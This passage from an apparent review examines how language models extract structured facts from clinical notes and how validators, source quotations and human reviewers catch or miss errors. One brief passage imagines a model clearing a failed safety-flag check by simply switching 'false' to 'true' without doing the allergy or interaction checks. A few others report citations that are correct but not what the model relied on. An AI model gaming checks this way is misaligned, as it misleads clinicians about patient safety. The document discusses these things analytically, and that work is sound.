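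The validator checked that each required field was present and held the right type of data. It then checked the value against a permitted list, a format or a numerical range, depending on the field. When it found an error, the software returned the output to the model for correction, along with the name of the field and the broken rule. It did this up to three times.

| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid after repair |
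|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemma2 9B | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| All 960 outputs | 89.0% | 99.0% |

Of the 106 outputs that failed at first, one round of repair fixed 77 and a second fixed 19. A third round fixed none of the remaining ten. Most of the failures would not have confused a human reader. For example, models wrote "BD" for "twice daily" where the schema required "BID", or put "CPT_" in front of a billing code. Shen counts 102 of the 106 as errors of this kind, where a value was either outside the permitted list or in the wrong format.

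One of the failures that repair could not fix is more worrying, because the model could have passed only by giving a wrong dosage unit. It gave mg/kg/hour, a normal way to express an infusion rate, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". The schema also required two safety flags, for checking allergies and screening drug interactions, to be "true". A model that returned "false" would get a validation error, which it could clear by changing the word without checking anything.

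The 99% therefore describes the form of the output. Shen did not test whether the content was clinically correct, and the validator would accept a well-formed code for a diagnosis that doesn't exist. In addition, the models proposed diagnoses and treatments for tidy written cases, which is a different task from extracting facts from real notes.

### A false output that passes every check

Suppose the system extracts a lump in the left breast from the invented note, marks it as affirmed and about the patient, and cites the quotation "a lump in the left breast" from note 1.

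| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Every required field is present | Pass |
| Person and status are permitted values | Pass |
| Note 1 exists and belongs to this patient | Pass |
| The quotation appears word for word in note 1 | Pass |
| The patient reported a lump | False: the patient denied it |

The quotation starts one word too late. If the system had to quote whole sentences, a clinician would see "Patient denies a lump in the left breast" next to "affirmed" and could correct the status in seconds, with no knowledge of the model. The example therefore partly supports the argument for source links, because a person can catch an error that the automatic checks can't detect, as long as the quotation is long enough and the person reads it.

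A developer could ask a second language model to compare each value with its quotation, but the results so far are not encouraging. Karim and Uzuner had their best model audit its own first answer against the transcript, which raised its F1 from 80.27% to 80.36%. In *CliniCIRCA*, a separate model judged 52 summaries of patients' histories and flagged 262 errors, but human reviewers upheld only 39, so a clinician checking those flags would dismiss about 85% of them.

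### Trusting the test results

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the second position the Validation View. It holds that clinicians may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices have to pass. Philosophers who defend it start from how medicine already works:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
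2. Plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
3. Clinical judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses can't always say what the decision rests on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.
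4. In medicine, then, careful testing is a better ground for trust than explanation, and software is easier to test than a doctor's intuition.
5. If the opaque model is more accurate, a hospital that chooses a readable one for its readability accepts more missed diagnoses and more needless tests.

Validation justifies using a model only for the task on which it was tested. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate, readable model in which they could change the weight for asthma. Defenders of validation reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use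 it to decide who needs intensive care. That seems right, but people can notice such a mismatch more easily in a model they can read.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add an objection to explanations of single outputs. Holm illustrates it with heat maps, which colour the parts of a medical image that most influenced a model. A red patch over part of a lung shows which area was important, but not what about it was important. The clinician has to guess, and people tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have noticed themselves. The heat map may therefore persuade clinicians without helping them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

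Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's overall behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases. For decisions about individual patients, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous tests in as many different populations as possible. The tests should show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't fare worse.

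In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticise another common method, in which a developer trains a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one and offers the simpler model's reasoning as the explanation. They argue that the imitation must be imperfect, since a perfect one would be no different from the original. Its reasons may therefore not be the real reasons for the output, and a clinician who accepts them gains only "ersatz understanding". The explanation can also change completely after a tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels of an image, and it may mislead people investigating a mistake. They also warn that if regulators insisted on explanations, developers would have to avoid models that are hard to imitate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic data.

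Rudin would replace such explanations with readable models. Babic and colleagues would instead have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, to show how the software performs when its intended users work with it. They compare this with prescribing, where a physician who knows nothing about a drug's trials can still reasonably rely on the FDA's approval. Most AI devices had weaker evidence behind them than this comparison suggests because, as Babic and colleagues point out, the FDA had cleared them for their similarity to existing products, usually without any trial. They make an exception for rationing. If software helps decide which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would give up some accuracy for a readable model, because fairness calls for clear reasons set out in advance.

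These objections don't apply to source links. A clinician has to guess what a red patch on a scan means, but can understand a quoted sentence by reading it. "Mother had breast cancer at 52" supports the value "mother" even if the model reached that value in some other way. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about predictions. A single pixel means nothing to a clinician, but a clinician can consider whether a health record entry such as blood glucose makes sense as a reason for a prediction.

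### One patient, and another hospital

A program's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one kind of item. Suppose a program is right about 95% of all items, and one item in ten concerns a relative. It could be right about 98% of the patients' own conditions but only 68% of their relatives' (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95). A nurse looking at "mother, breast cancer" would then have much less reason to trust it than the overall figure suggests. Testing relatives' conditions separately would reveal this problem, but nobody can test every combination of wording, specialty and patient. And even with a reliable figure of 98%, the nurse wouldn't know which items were wrong.

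Results can also differ between hospitals. A breast clinic and a fracture clinic might both use a program that finds 90% of the notes with a family history of breast cancer and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The family history appears in 20% of the breast clinic's notes and 2% of the fracture clinic's.

- Precision at the breast clinic = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 82%
- Precision at the fracture clinic = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) = 27%

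The program behaves identically in both places, yet nearly three quarters of its findings at the fracture clinic are wrong. Different abbreviations and note templates would probably change its error rates as well. Advocates of validation know this, so Ghassemi and colleagues ask for tests in many populations. But the review of studies on medical summaries found that researchers seldom run such tests.

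Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can ask for both validation and explanation rather than choose between them. They note that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients and soon go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, suggesting that complex software may be more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because the operator has to understand how it can fail.

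Holm argues that validation alone is not enough when doctor and patient have to decide together. Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above a less drastic treatment, so the patient can't weigh the reasons against her own priorities. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions.

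Holm responds to the objection that explanations only approximate the model by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which also simplifies and still explains how gases behave. But scientists have tested the gas law thoroughly and know where it fails, and Holm concedes that explanations of AI models have yet to meet that standard. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also defends explanations against the same objection.

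A more basic weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a doctor can check what software extracts from a note. The doctor can look up whether the note attributes the cancer to the mother, and a source link makes that quick. For lithium, the average result from trials is the best guide available, because a doctor can't look up whether the drug will help a particular patient. The argument for validation is stronger when a hospital extracts data from a million notes for research, because nobody will read them all and the researchers have to rely mainly on the measured error rate.

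### Rules and language models compared

Readability is a weaker reason to choose rules if they miss many more facts than a language model does. Few studies from the past two years compare the two directly. In the one by Hooman and colleagues, the rules raised far fewer false alarms than a language model given only the note, but they missed more findings. Missing more findings is a disadvantage for a program meant to catch cancer early, but it does not make rules obsolete.

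Karim and Uzuner's results show how much the performance of language models varies, though they did not test any rules. They used 199 invented transcripts containing 2,552 observations. Some versions of the software searched 122 annotated transcripts for the most similar ones and added them to the prompt as worked examples.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, full schema | 72.9% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
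| Llama 4, shortened schema, worked examples | 78.6% | 68.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.2, full schema | 82.0% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2, full schema, worked examples | 78.6% | 82.0% | 80.3% |

Recall rises by 29 percentage points from the first row to the last. A hospital that switched from rules to a poorly chosen model could easily miss more than before. Even the best version in the table missed about 460 observations. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so current systems may well do better.

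*CliniCIRCA* reports a lower error rate on real discharge summaries. Reviewers, including two psychiatric clinicians, corrected 629 of the 15,891 events that a language model had extracted and dated, or about 4%. That figure is a poor measure of what the model left out. An automated comparison found about 81% of the notes' medical concepts in the extracted events, although some of the missing concepts may not have belonged in a timeline.

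Rules probably still make sense for a narrow task with predictable wording, especially if false alarms are a serious problem. They are much harder to justify for a schema like the one with 193 types of observation. In the labelled data, 55 of those types appear five times or fewer, so rule writers would have very few examples of how nurses express them.

### What the law asks people to be able to see

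In the United States, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, a professional can review the basis of its recommendations. Congress set this condition in 2016. The FDA explains how to meet it in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier. So that professionals rely mainly on their own judgement, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

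- the intended use, users and patients
- the medical information that the software needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

The list draws on both positions, since it includes evidence about the patient as well as test results. It doesn't require a readable model. The FDA names AI among the acceptable methods and asks for a plain-language description however complex the software is. It also advises developers to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, which a source link alone doesn't do. In one of its examples, software considers a patient's family history, earlier mammograms and BRCA1 status (whether she carries a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer) and suggests more frequent mammograms.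 A quotation about her mother's cancer would let a doctor check one input, but the doctor would also need to see which guideline criterion that cancer met.

The test concerns recommendations, so it doesn't apply to software that only displays or prints medical information. Software for urgent decisions can't pass it, because the FDA believes professionals would have too little time for a review. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

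If software fails the test, its developer can still seek to sell it as a medical device under FDA oversight. The rules for devices that use generative AI may change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article requires developers to use a model whose workings people can follow.

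Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used to decide on access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The rules for medical devices could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate them mainly under medical-device law, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* explains. Software that only copies facts from notes into a research registry may fall outside the high-risk rules.

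## Which errors a structure exposes and which it hides

Whether a clinician can see a mistake in structured output depends on the kind of mistake and on whether the screen also shows the source text. The table lists four errors that software could make when structuring this invented note: "Mother had breast cancer at 52. Patient denies a lump in the left breast."

| Error | Output | With the output alone | With the source passage |
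|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Mother, breast cancer at 25 | Hard to notice, because 25 is rare but possible | Easy: the passage gives 52 |
| Wrong attachment | Patient, breast cancer at 52 | Hard, unless the reader knows the patient | Easy, if the passage includes "Mother" |
| Invented value | Mother, stage II breast cancer | Hard | Easy: the passage gives no stage |
| Omission | Mother, breast cancer at 52, and nothing else | Hard, unless the form has an empty field for lumps | Still hard, because no passage appears for the lump |

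A reader who sees only the output can catch values that are impossible or contradict something the reader already knows. For example, a 40-year-old patient can't have had cancer at 52. Seeing the source passage can, in principle, help a great deal with the first three errors, but it hardly helps with omissions.

### The Bern mammography system

A study from Bern University Hospital shows in detail what frames reveal and lose. *Enhancing Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers (BERT) With Frame Semantics* (Reichenpfader, Knupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns German mammography reports into structured findings. The program uses BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots, to label words in a report rather than write new text.

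The program looks for "facts", a format that Steinkamp and colleagues based on frame semantics in 2019. A fact is one unbroken stretch of text that contains an anchor, the word or phrase that identifies the fact, and may contain modifiers, which add details such as size or position.

1. It gives a first model the report and the name of a fact type, such as "Cutis described" (the cutis is the skin).
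2. The model marks where the matching passage starts and ends. In the team's example, it selects "Regular display of cutis".
3. A second model labels the words in that passage, with "cutis" as the skin and "Regular display" as its state.
4. The program puts the labelled words into a template and starts again with the next fact type.
5. A separate terminology server looks up standard medical codes for each labelled item.

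Two computer scientists drafted the schema from BI-RADS, a standard for reporting breast images, and a radiologist and a radiation oncologist added what BI-RADS lacked. In each of three rounds of testing, two members of a group of four (three physicians and a medical student) annotated seven reports. The team then discussed the differences and revised the schema and its instructions. The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

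| Round | Facts | Anchors | Modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

By the third round, the clinicians largely agreed on where the facts were, but much less on how to label the words inside them. Each round covered only seven reports, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, the weaker agreement makes the modifiers harder to review, like the rarer roles in the cancer frames.

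### Mistakes that anyone can read

To test the program, a radiology resident wrote 21 synthetic reports and a senior radiologist checked them. One radiation oncologist then judged whether each item the program extracted was right. The program got 197 of 205 facts right (96.1%) and 495 of 497 anchors and modifiers (99.6%). The team also had Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model, read the reports and fill in a template based on the same schema. Llama got about 91% of facts and 87% of anchors and modifiers right.

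All ten of the Bern program's errors involved one of four phrases.

| Text in the report | Program's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "No retracted areas" | Asymmetry (3 times), foreign material (once) | Additional result |
| "No evidence of malignancy" | Recommendation for further examination (twice), foreign material (once) | Additional result |
| "Mamilla distance 54mm" | Nipple region (once) | Position, as distance from the nipple |
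| "No" | Dignity (twice) | Negation |

("Dignity" is a German medical term for whether a growth is benign or malignant.)

These errors are good evidence in favor of structured output. Anyone who can read a mammography report can see, without knowing anything about BERT, that "No evidence of malignancy" doesn't describe foreign material. But the reader needs to see the phrase. If the screen showed only the label "Foreign material described", a clinician might assume that the report mentioned a surgical clip or an implant.

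A label can assert a finding that the report doesn't contain, as "foreign material" does here, even though the program can only select words that are in the report. Reichenpfader and colleagues argue that this restriction effectively rules out hallucination, but it only prevents made-up words. One likely cause of the unsupported labels is that every question in the first model's training data had an answer in the report, so the model had no examples of returning nothing. The team expects that adding questions without answers would improve it. Llama had a similar weakness and tended to generate unsupported content when the report had no information for a field.

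The oncologist judged only what the programs returned, so the percentages measure precision. A program that returned only one correct fact per report would have scored 100%. The study doesn't report how many facts either program missed in the 21 reports, so Llama may have found more or fewer facts than the Bern program.

An earlier test on real reports gives some idea of the omissions. When the second model was given passages that clinicians had already marked as facts, its recall was about 81%, averaged over the types of label, so it failed to label roughly a fifth of the items correctly. The first model can also miss a passage altogether, in which case the second model never receives it.

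### Meaning that does not fit the form

One of the synthetic reports describes a lesion "In the left breast" and continues, "No calcifications. Distance to the nipple is 54 mm." A radiologist knows this all refers to the left breast. The Bern program can only extract each fact from one unbroken passage, so "No calcifications" would be recorded without a side. The team noticed this limit because radiologists describe each breast separately and may name the side only once.

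A source link would not expose the loss if it showed only the passage the program extracted. The reader would see "No calcifications" next to the same words in the source. An evaluator who marks extracted items as right or wrong could also accept the item, because it contains nothing false.

Wajsbürt and Tannier (2023), in *An end-to-end neural model based on cliques and scopes for frame extraction*, built a system for French breast imaging reports that finds the relevant words anywhere in a report and groups them into frames. It gives each word a scope, the stretch of text to which the word applies, so a heading such as "Left:" can cover every lesion described below it. Without scopes, the F1 for frames with all their labels correct fell from 72.2 to 66.9.

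The task is harder, though, and for lesions and other findings the F1 was only 62.9 on the 40 test reports. A system that can apply "left" from a heading to a lesion can also apply it to the wrong lesion. A reader would need to see both the heading and the description of the lesion to catch that error. The French system also fills some fields without linking them to specific words. For instance, it may infer from a verb's tense that a finding is in the past, and a reader checking that value would have no highlighted word to look at.

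Converting words into codes can lose meaning too. For the 21 synthetic reports, the Bern terminology server returned 3,582 codes, of which the oncologist judged 2,303 (64%) plausible. The server offered about seven codes per extracted item, so an item with some implausible codes may still have had a good one. The team blames the low figure mainly on SNOMED CT, a large international terminology and one of the two the server used. Codes are also harder for a clinician to check, because the words "round lesion" can be judged at a glance but a numeric code has to be looked up.

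An empty field can also be ambiguous. *Who Fails Where?*, the study of endometriosis ultrasound reports, used a protocol in which "0" and "NA" could each mean "not detected" or "not recorded", and the researchers scored both codes as the same. The difference between those meanings matters to a surgeon, who can be reassured by a scan that found no nodule but not by a report that never mentions nodules.

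Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, told their model to distinguish "not documented" from a documented "no". But when the record contained no evidence that a patient had received a drug, they scored "never administered" and "not documented" as the same answer. That may be reasonable if the hospital has treated the patient from the start, but less so if earlier records are missing.

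### Permitted values that are wrong

*Who Fails Where?* also measured how often language models get the fields of such a form wrong. The researchers had three small models fill in 185 fields for each of 49 reports and compared them with a clinical research assistant who did the same work by hand.

| Who filled in the form | Fields correct | Wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 3 |
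| gpt-oss 20B | 86.0% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 39 |

The best model's accuracy also varied more from report to report than that of the other two. On a few reports it fell below 65%, which means more than 60 wrong fields. Some of the worst reports had unusual formatting, and others had many negated or conditional findings. A reviewer used to a few errors per page might not expect so many errors in one report.

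The best model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but on only 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of categories. (These figures can't average to 86%, since 157 of the 185 fields are categories, so they are more useful for comparing types of field than as exact rates.) A simple program can catch many mistakes in dates and numbers, such as a date in the wrong format or a measurement with a missing dimension. But if the model selects "absent" for a nodule that the report describes, the entry looks the same as a correct one. The form therefore makes errors easiest to catch in dates and numbers, which this model got wrong least often.

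Naming the seven most important fields in the prompt raised accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a gain much smaller than the normal variation between reports. Larger and newer models would probably make fewer errors, but a wrong category would be just as hard to spot without the source.

### Real quotations that do not support the value

A quotation next to each value should expose wrong categories if it contains the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 14 models had to answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Eleven of the models gave a real quotation for more than 90% of their claims. But the real quotations fully supported between 34% and 79% of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model.

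Most of the other claims had partial support. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. The quotation recommended discussing aspirin but didn't say when to start. Contradictions were very rare. A language model made these judgements, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70.

Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37% of all its claims. When the researchers had another model search the guideline sections that Opus had read, the supported share rose to 85%. Most of the claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but a clinician reading only the quotations couldn't have fully confirmed many of them.

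Guidelines differ from patient notes, so the rates may not carry over to extraction. Shorter claims also had better support than longer ones. This favours structured fields, since a quotation can more easily support a single value such as "mother" than a sentence with three details.

Moll and colleagues' system searches the records of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and answers questions such as whether a patient has ever received a certain drug. Two clinicians rated the citations for 96 answers, half of which matched the answer experts had agreed on.

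| Answer | Citations fully supported it | Citations did not fully support it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the experts | 48 | 0 |
| Differed from the experts | 26 | 22 |

All 22 answers with weak support differed from the experts', so weak support was a reliable warning in this sample. But another 26 answers differed despite having full support, so a clinician checking citations would have missed them. Not all 26 were errors. A senior haematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from the experts' in the same run, and judged that 39 were defensible and that in 11 the system was right and the experts were wrong. The two clinicians could see the experts' answers while rating the citations, which may have made them stricter with the answers that differed.

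A wrong answer can come with an accurate, relevant quotation. For example, a record may contain an old note saying that a patient is taking a drug and a newer one saying that the patient has stopped, and an answer may quote only the old note. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for software that investigates patient records, tries to cover this by separately scoring whether the cited record exists, whether it supports the claim, and how much of the evidence needed for the case the software found.

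### Answers with nothing to quote

When software reports that a finding is absent, it usually has no passage to quote. Hooman and colleagues, whose system looks for signs of colorectal cancer, therefore added a second stage that searched the note for evidence of "yes" whenever the model answered "no". It reported such evidence for 189 claims, just over half of the 367 that it sent back for correction. Many of the 189 were probably false alarms, since most of the 367 claims kept their original answer when rechecked.

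The researchers then looked for missed symptoms among the "no" answers that the model had been uncertain about. Of these 571 answers, 53 were wrong. A targeted second review by the system corrected five of the 53 but also changed 35 correct answers from "no" to "yes".

Omissions were hard to see in the family history results. Of the 578 notes, 18 recorded a family history of colorectal cancer. After all its checks, the system identified three of them, all correctly. A clinician who reviewed those three findings with their quotations would have seen no errors, although the system had missed the other 15. The miss rate is uncertain with only 18 cases, but omissions would be just as hard to see on the screen in a larger sample.

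### Readable labels and real reasons

A source link identifies a passage but doesn't explain why the software assigned the label. In Bern, a reader can see that the program labeled the phrase "No evidence of malignancy" as foreign material, but not the likely reason, which is that the training data lacked questions without answers. The violence frames also don't show why the neural parser behind them produced its output.

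*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) gives the usual terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to citations. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that passage. A model may answer from memory and then find a passage that supports the answer, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

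Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation shifts from one source to another. In one example, a small language model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words from that answer into an unrelated passage about a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television passage, although the Ledger article was still available.

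This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. When the researchers removed the four words as a control, all but a handful of the citations moved back. The test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not which passage, if any, the model used to find the answer. Nobody has established that the rates are similar for clinical notes.

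Reasons that models state in their own words may be less reliable still. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from medical licensing exams and asked for the clinical concepts behind each answer. When they removed each concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) similarly deleted one step at a time from the model's written reasoning on 100 exam questions. Only about a tenth of the steps affected the answer, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

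Deletion tests probably overstate the problem. If a patient has four signs of pneumonia, a good doctor will still diagnose pneumonia after losing any one of them, even though all four were real reasons for the diagnosis. This might also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones. A deletion test is more informative when the answer depends on a single piece of evidence, such as "Mother" in the invented note.

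Some models do come with faithful explanations. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, predicts whether a clinical trial will finish by checking its protocol for named concepts and adding up their weights:

log-odds of the outcome = *b* + Σ*j* *w*j *z*j

Here *z*j is 1 if concept *j* appears in the protocol and 0 if it doesn't, *w*j is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A list of the concepts and their weights fully describes the sum. But the concepts come from patterns inside a neural network, and a language model gave them readable names. A second model then tried to use each name to pick out the passages in which the pattern was active. Only 1,772 of 11,082 names passed. The others may have sounded just as sensible, which is a good reason to test readable labels before relying on them.

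Faithfulness matters less for checking a single extracted value, because a good quotation can show whether the value is correct, however the model found it. The quotation does have to be sufficient for a person, though, and *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) points out that a passage may be enough for a model to repeat its answer without being enough for a human to reach it. Faithfulness becomes important for predicting how the software will handle the next note, because a correct value with a good quotation may have come from a method that fails on other notes.

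### Knowing what the software never looked for

Defenders of structured output argue that readers can use a fixed schema to see which facts the software was never set up to extract, even though the schema can't reveal every fact the software missed.

The Bern schema originally had 24 types of fact and 66 types of modifier for a complete mammography report. The clinicians annotated only the findings section, where four of the fact types and 26 of the modifiers never appeared. The team dropped another six fact types and 14 modifiers because each had fewer than 20 examples. The finished program extracts 14 types of fact with 26 types of modifier. A radiologist who has that list knows that a blank for any of the other ten fact types is not evidence about the patient, because the program does not extract them.

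A free-text summary doesn't come with a list of the types of fact it covers. If it doesn't mention an implant, the reader can't tell whether the report mentioned none, the model overlooked it, or the model considered it unimportant. Such a list is an advantage of a schema and takes little effort to publish, but it has to match what the model actually extracts. Someone who read the original Bern schema would expect 24 types of fact, and might be reassured by a blank for one of the ten missing types. The six that the team dropped for lack of examples were rare in the reports, and a busy clinician may be especially likely to forget to check for something rare.

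The list doesn't reveal facts that the software looked for but missed. An empty "foreign material" field could mean that the report mentions none or that the program failed to find it. A list of fields also doesn't always show the limits of the search. For example, the names of the seven slots in the cancer-history frame don't show that the program ignores lumps, so a reader would also need its word list to learn this.

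## Whether reviewing structured output beats working unaided

Structured output that hides some errors may still be worth using, because people who read records without help also make mistakes. Several research teams have compared reviewing the values that software extracted for a form with finding those values by hand. Some found that the software saved time, some found that it improved accuracy, and only a few found both.

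### Facts scattered over hundreds of notes

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, keeps a research database of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, partly to study how often they develop bowel cancer. Junior doctors fill it in by reading the patients' records. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, tested whether reviewers did better when a language model filled in the fields first. The model was MedGemma 3, a Google model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

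1. The software divides a patient's notes into batches, and the model fills in the schema for each batch, with a source link for every value.
2. Fixed rules combine the answers from different batches.
3. The software asks a second round of questions that depend on the first. For example, it skips the details of a cancer if the first round found no history of cancer.
4. The reviewer sees each value with a timeline of the notes behind it, and can open the full note with the relevant passage highlighted.

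One omission can lead to another at the third step. If the model misses a patient's cancer in the first round, it never searches for the treatment.

Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed 20 patients, ten by hand and ten with the software. The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the software. The reviewers got 142 of 207 values right (68%) by hand and 185 of 207 (89%) with the software.

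The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. The patients had a median of 279 notes, and a typical note was about 1,480 characters long, which comes to roughly 70,000 words per patient. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 2,400 of those words in 9.4 minutes, so the unaided reviewers had to choose which few notes to read.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects facts that few notes mention. Suppose a fact appears in *k* of a patient's *N* notes, and a reviewer opens *n* notes at random. The chance of finding the fact is about

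1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

A reviewer who opens ten of 279 notes at random has a 99% chance of seeing a smoking history recorded in 100 of them, but only a 10% chance of seeing a family history recorded in three. Real reviewers choose notes more sensibly than this, but the software processes every note except those with irrelevant titles.

The results mostly fit this account. For facts that are easy to find, such as smoking history and the type of bowel disease, accuracy was similar with and without the software, and reviewers saved no significant time. Accuracy improved most for facts that reviewers had to piece together from several notes. Reviewers took a median of 65 seconds to find the date of diagnosis by hand and 13 seconds with the software. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a person under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention.

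They cite family history of cancer as one example of a field where the software made the search easier. But when they tested the model by itself, it extracted no values for that field, so any gain there needs another explanation.

The accuracy figures are also less certain than they look, because one clinician set all the reference answers. The researchers checked these answers against values that independent reviewers had agreed on. The methods section reports an 81% match, but the discussion reports a perfect match among reviewers who worked by hand. If the lower figure is right, some of the reviewers' "errors" may have been mistakes in the reference answers.

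A more important limitation for judging structured output is that the interface let reviewers correct values the model had extracted, but not see or add values it had missed. This may exaggerate the time saving, because assisted reviewers had little reason to look for missing values, whereas an unaided reviewer who hasn't found a family history has to decide whether to keep looking. The researchers want to let reviewers add missing values in future.

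### What the reviewer adds to the software

The Mount Sinai study doesn't show whether the reviewers improved on the model, because the test of the model alone covered a different set of fields. In that test, the model averaged 92% on nine fields but 69% overall, because the other three fields had no extracted values and were counted as zero.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the software alone in *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*. Their system used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to extract 16 variables from the records of 91 patients who had received a replacement lens in the eye. It gave the reviewer each value with a snippet of the source text and its location in the chart. Three clinical reviewers agreed on the reference answers.

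| Method | Accuracy, all variables | Accuracy, complications | Average time per chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician by hand | 82.3% | 78.9% | 25.2 minutes |
| Clinician with software | 97.1% | 95.6% | 8.8 minutes |
| Software alone | 94.3% | 92.6% | 80 seconds |

Assistance raised the clinician's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, but the software alone was already 12 points more accurate than the clinician working by hand. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software's answers rather than the clinician's review. The review was still worthwhile because it removed about half of the software's remaining errors, cutting the error rate from 5.7% to 2.9%. It took about seven and a half minutes per chart.

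The clinician working by hand tended to miss complications when a patient had made many visits or when the note described a sign as slight, such as "trace" inflammation. This resembles the search problem at Mount Sinai. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the same clinician reviewed the charts both by hand and with the structured output, which weakens their comparison of the two methods. If one clinician did both, remembering a chart from the first review would have helped in the second.

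The researchers also found that structure can make the model more accurate. It was right 92.6% of the time when it extracted complications step by step into a fixed format, with automatic checks, compared with 54.0% when it was given the whole chart without those constraints. The two set-ups differed in more than output format, but the result suggests that a schema can make a form more accurate before anyone reviews it.

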